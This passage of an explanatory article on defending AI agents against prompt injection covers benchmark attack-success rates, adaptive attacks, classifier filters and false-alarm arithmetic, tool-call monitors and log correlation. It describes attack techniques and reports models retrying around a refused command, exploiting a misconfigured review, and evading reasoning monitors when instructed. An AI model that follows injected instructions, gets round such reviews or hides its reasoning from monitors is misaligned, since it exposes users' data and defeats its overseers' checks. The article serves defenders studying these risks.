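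Gray Swan also publishes its own results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, while attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* includes a figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models with downloadable weights, such as Nemotron and Kimi, were generally easier to manipulate, and a company that hosts one must also supply its own safeguards.

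A second benchmark, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor modelled the attacks on ones it had found in real products.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
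| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% or 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | not tested |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two Gray Swan scores, 20.0% from Anthropic's system card and 27.0% from OpenAI's. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, and Gray Swan's tracker has since moved to version 2.0 of the benchmark. A difference of a few points between companies' reports may therefore not reflect a real difference between models. On FrontierBreach, the margin of error is 2.9 points either way for Gemini 4 Argon and 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra, so their order could be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for different attack sets or chance to explain.

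Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate on one benchmark but a much higher rate on the other, even with fewer attempts. It did even worse in the role-spoofing tests by Edelman and colleagues. Each score measures resistance to one set of attacks. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, which fits the research on role confusion.

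OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained for the purpose. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers a related model, which failed about fourteen times as often as Astra. Sol did only slightly better than the GPT-5.6 models, which failed 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Both GPT-6 models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which users themselves try to override the developer's rules. Data theft through an agent usually depends on indirect attacks, so the indirect figure is more useful to a buyer.

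Human attackers still find new ways to break models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a competition, held from November 16 to 27, 2026, that mixed prompt injections with jailbreaks. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, which suggests that skill matters.

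An earlier competition covered indirect injection alone. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models, so an attacker does not always need a new strategy for each product. The competition also tested whether attackers could keep the user from noticing the attack (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). A user who sees only a normal answer cannot be expected to report an attack.

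### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that resists 99% of attacks would therefore probably fail against an attacker who could keep trying.

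Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the risk of repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks got past that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. A failure that was unlikely on one attempt became likely over 100, but the increase was smaller than the formula predicts. Starting from 4.7%, it gives 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Its predictions are too high when some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost everything, because repeated attempts at a resistant scenario add little.

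Attackers can make many attempts. They can email every employee of a company, although a hundred copies of one email are far from a hundred independent attempts. They can also test an attack on their own accounts, as Radware's researchers did while developing ShadowLeak, and send the victim only the version that works, so the failed attempts don't appear in the victim's logs.

The product around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser. Attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without the product's safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that builds its own browser agent on the same model may not have those safeguards, in which case 31.5% is the better guide to its risk. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may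 have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios.

Safeguards helped less in an earlier test that allowed more attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rate also depended on where the model worked. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

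### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a new defence with existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence can adjust the attack until it gets through. This is called an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, refined using human testers, automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient methods (which calculate which changes to the text will help most). The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

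These tests were demanding because the attackers could try repeatedly and learn from each result. A criminal who sends one email to an unfamiliar company may never learn why it failed, but many companies use the same few assistants, so a criminal can practise on an ordinary subscription. The study shows that a defence's score against old attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against someone who studies it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a commissioned test of Claude Code found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each, and Johann Rehberger then reported success rates of roughly 60% to 80% on a small sample.

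Developers have responded by training models against adaptive attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models to resist. Because Astra learned from this kind of attacker, its score of 99.79% against GPT-Red is weaker evidence than its result on Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside OpenAI.

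Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by a team from three universities: Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden. They ran two automated attackers against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks.

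The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates exaggerate the everyday risk. The sample is also small, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups they tried. The researchers suspect that once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording that trick. The automated attackers' built-in checks for variety measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters.

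The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding new ones. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Existing attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% compared with 61.86%, so the safety gain did not come from refusing ordinary tasks.

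This is a real improvement on the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, though the results can't be compared directly because the models, tasks and attackers differ. A 10% success rate after 250 tries would still be worthwhile for an attacker who can practise beforehand.

### Filters and false alarms

Most filters are small classifier models that a company can add to any agent and update without retraining the main model. But attackers can adapt to them, and malicious text can look harmless. EchoLeak's email passed Microsoft's classifier because it was written like a note to a colleague. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a demonstration, disclosed in August 2026, in which encrypted instructions passed the filters and Grok then decrypted them.

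A filter that blocks attacks can also keep the agent from finishing its task. PromptGuard, which removes any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test on Qwen3-4B. But the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks, because the flagged documents also contained information it needed. Removing only the suspicious sentences would keep more of that information, but the filter would have to identify them correctly.

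Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, and one document in 10,000 contains an attack. A million documents then include 100 attacks:

attacks flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

clean documents flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are correct: 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Staff who checked every alarm would open about 100 clean documents for each attack they found. A filter that caught every attack would barely reduce that number, because the false alarms come from the clean documents. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could flag only about one clean document in 10,000. The attack frequency in this example is invented, and a company under sustained attack would see fewer false alarms for each real attack.

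Automatic blocking avoids the checking but loses 9,999 legitimate documents. That may be acceptable for some agents, such as one that skims news pages and can easily find another source. It is harder to justify for an accounts agent, which would lose one invoice in a hundred.

Microsoft recommends its Prompt Shields filter for tool results and tool descriptions. It also advises companies to check the descriptions for commands, which it says don't belong there. The false alarms in the Log-To-Leak tests showed that commands alone are a poor signal. They would be more useful if they appeared in a description that had none when the company approved it.

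### Checking what the agent does

A monitor examines the agent's tool calls, so it can catch attacks whose text looked innocent and leaks that involve no hostile text at all. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Before OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the data exfiltration rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. If ambiguity caused these leaks, a filter looking for planted instructions would have had little to find.

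The simplest monitors apply fixed rules to the inputs to a tool call. Microsoft's data loss prevention software, for instance, can block a call that contains sensitive data. Such rules work well for data with a recognisable format, such as a card number sent as plain digits. Encoding the data can defeat them, as it defeated the check in Perplexity's Comet browser. They are also hard to apply to a tool that normally needs sensitive data, such as the bank-details checker in Microsoft's invoice scenario.

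Other monitors use a second model to judge the action. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's Codex, does this for certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. It blocks commands it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. When OpenAI tested how agents reacted to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by sending a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs it exploited mistakes in how the testers had configured the review. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. A monitor therefore has to examine retries as strictly as the original request, as Reprompt also showed.

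A monitoring model needs some context to decide whether a tool call is suspicious. If it reads the email that influenced the agent, the attacker can try to deceive it with the same email. If it sees only the user's request and the tool calls, the attacker has less opportunity to deceive it, but it may lack the information to tell why a legitimate step was necessary. This limited view suits narrow tasks. The monitor could easily tell that a request to summarise one GitHub issue doesn't require publishing a private file, but it would be much less useful when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says.

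Some monitors also read the model's private reasoning. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, mainly to catch the model acting against its instructions, and this might also catch a hijacked agent. But Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra's successor is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. An attacker could plausibly plant an email that tells the agent to evade monitors. The tool call is harder to disguise because it still has to send the data somewhere.

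None of these monitors would have noticed postmark-mcp's blind copies, which the server added after the agent's call.

### Microsoft's advice on joining records

Each step of Microsoft's invoice scenario looked normal, so Microsoft warns that default alerts may not trigger. In June 2026, it advised combining records that companies often keep separately and looking for unusual sequences.

The company sends its records of MCP server activity to Microsoft Sentinel, a system that collects security logs, and compares them with records of the agent's behaviour. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps lists outside addresses that an agent has only recently started contacting. Microsoft's Purview audit logs provide evidence for later investigations. Microsoft also recommends giving every agent its own identity in the company's login system, which would help investigators distinguish an agent's actions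 from an employee's.

The company then establishes what each agent normally does and sets alerts for departures from it. Microsoft names new destinations, extra inputs in tool calls and unusual queries. Applied to the invoice scenario, the combined records would look something like this:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Tool definitions | The bank-details tool's description has changed since approval |
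| User's request | A question about one supplier |
| Database queries | The agent fetched thirty unpaid invoices |
| Tool calls | The request to the bank-details tool has an input it never had before |
| Network connections | Nothing unusual, because the server was already approved |

An alert for new destinations would have missed this theft. The extra input and the thirty invoices are the useful signals, particularly if they appear soon after the description changes. To connect them, the company needs every record to include a shared task identifier, or at least accurate times and the agent's identity.

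Combining signals also reduces false alarms. Suppose a monitor on tool calls has the same error rates as the filter in the earlier example and makes its mistakes independently. Of the million documents, about 98 attacks and 100 clean documents would trigger both alarms, so about half the joint alarms would be correct, instead of 1% with the filter alone. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since an unusual but legitimate document can lead to unusual actions. An attack that gets past either check would not trigger a joint alarm, so a company should still record alarms from only one check.

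Microsoft gives no test results for this method. It works only if the company set up the records beforehand, and a new agent has no past behaviour to compare with. Alerts on unusual behaviour can also fire when employees start using an agent for a new kind of work. Complete records of tool calls contain the same private data the company is trying to protect, so the company needs to limit access to them too.

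### Leaks outside the company's records

A company can combine only the records it has. ShadowLeak's request left from OpenAI's servers, and the upload in Rehberger's demonstration left from Anthropic's, so the company's own network records could not have revealed either.

To investigate such a leak, the customer needs the provider's record of every page the agent opened and every tool it called, with full addresses and inputs. A list of conversations is not enough, because the agent's answer may look normal. The provider can also run the monitor itself, as OpenAI does for Astra, and stop the request before it goes out. The customer then has to trust a system it cannot inspect, and the provider may not know which of the customer's files are confidential.

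An outside MCP server creates a similar gap. The company can record what its agent sent to the server but not what the server did with it. If the server's operator is the attacker, as in the invoice scenario, the operator's logs are no help.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most known attacks that manipulated a model into leaking data were researchers' demonstrations. The real thefts, through postmark-mcp and at Mittwald, did not work this way, and the Deadbugz campaign has no confirmed victims.

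In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that cybercriminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. An average cost implies that some companies have suffered such breaches, but it doesn't show how many.

The small number of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. A successful attack can leave the user with a correct answer and the company with normal-looking records, so many victims would not know they had anything to report. Decoy servers provide better evidence because their owners record everything that happens on them. Those run by Wiz and AWS have already caught real intruders.
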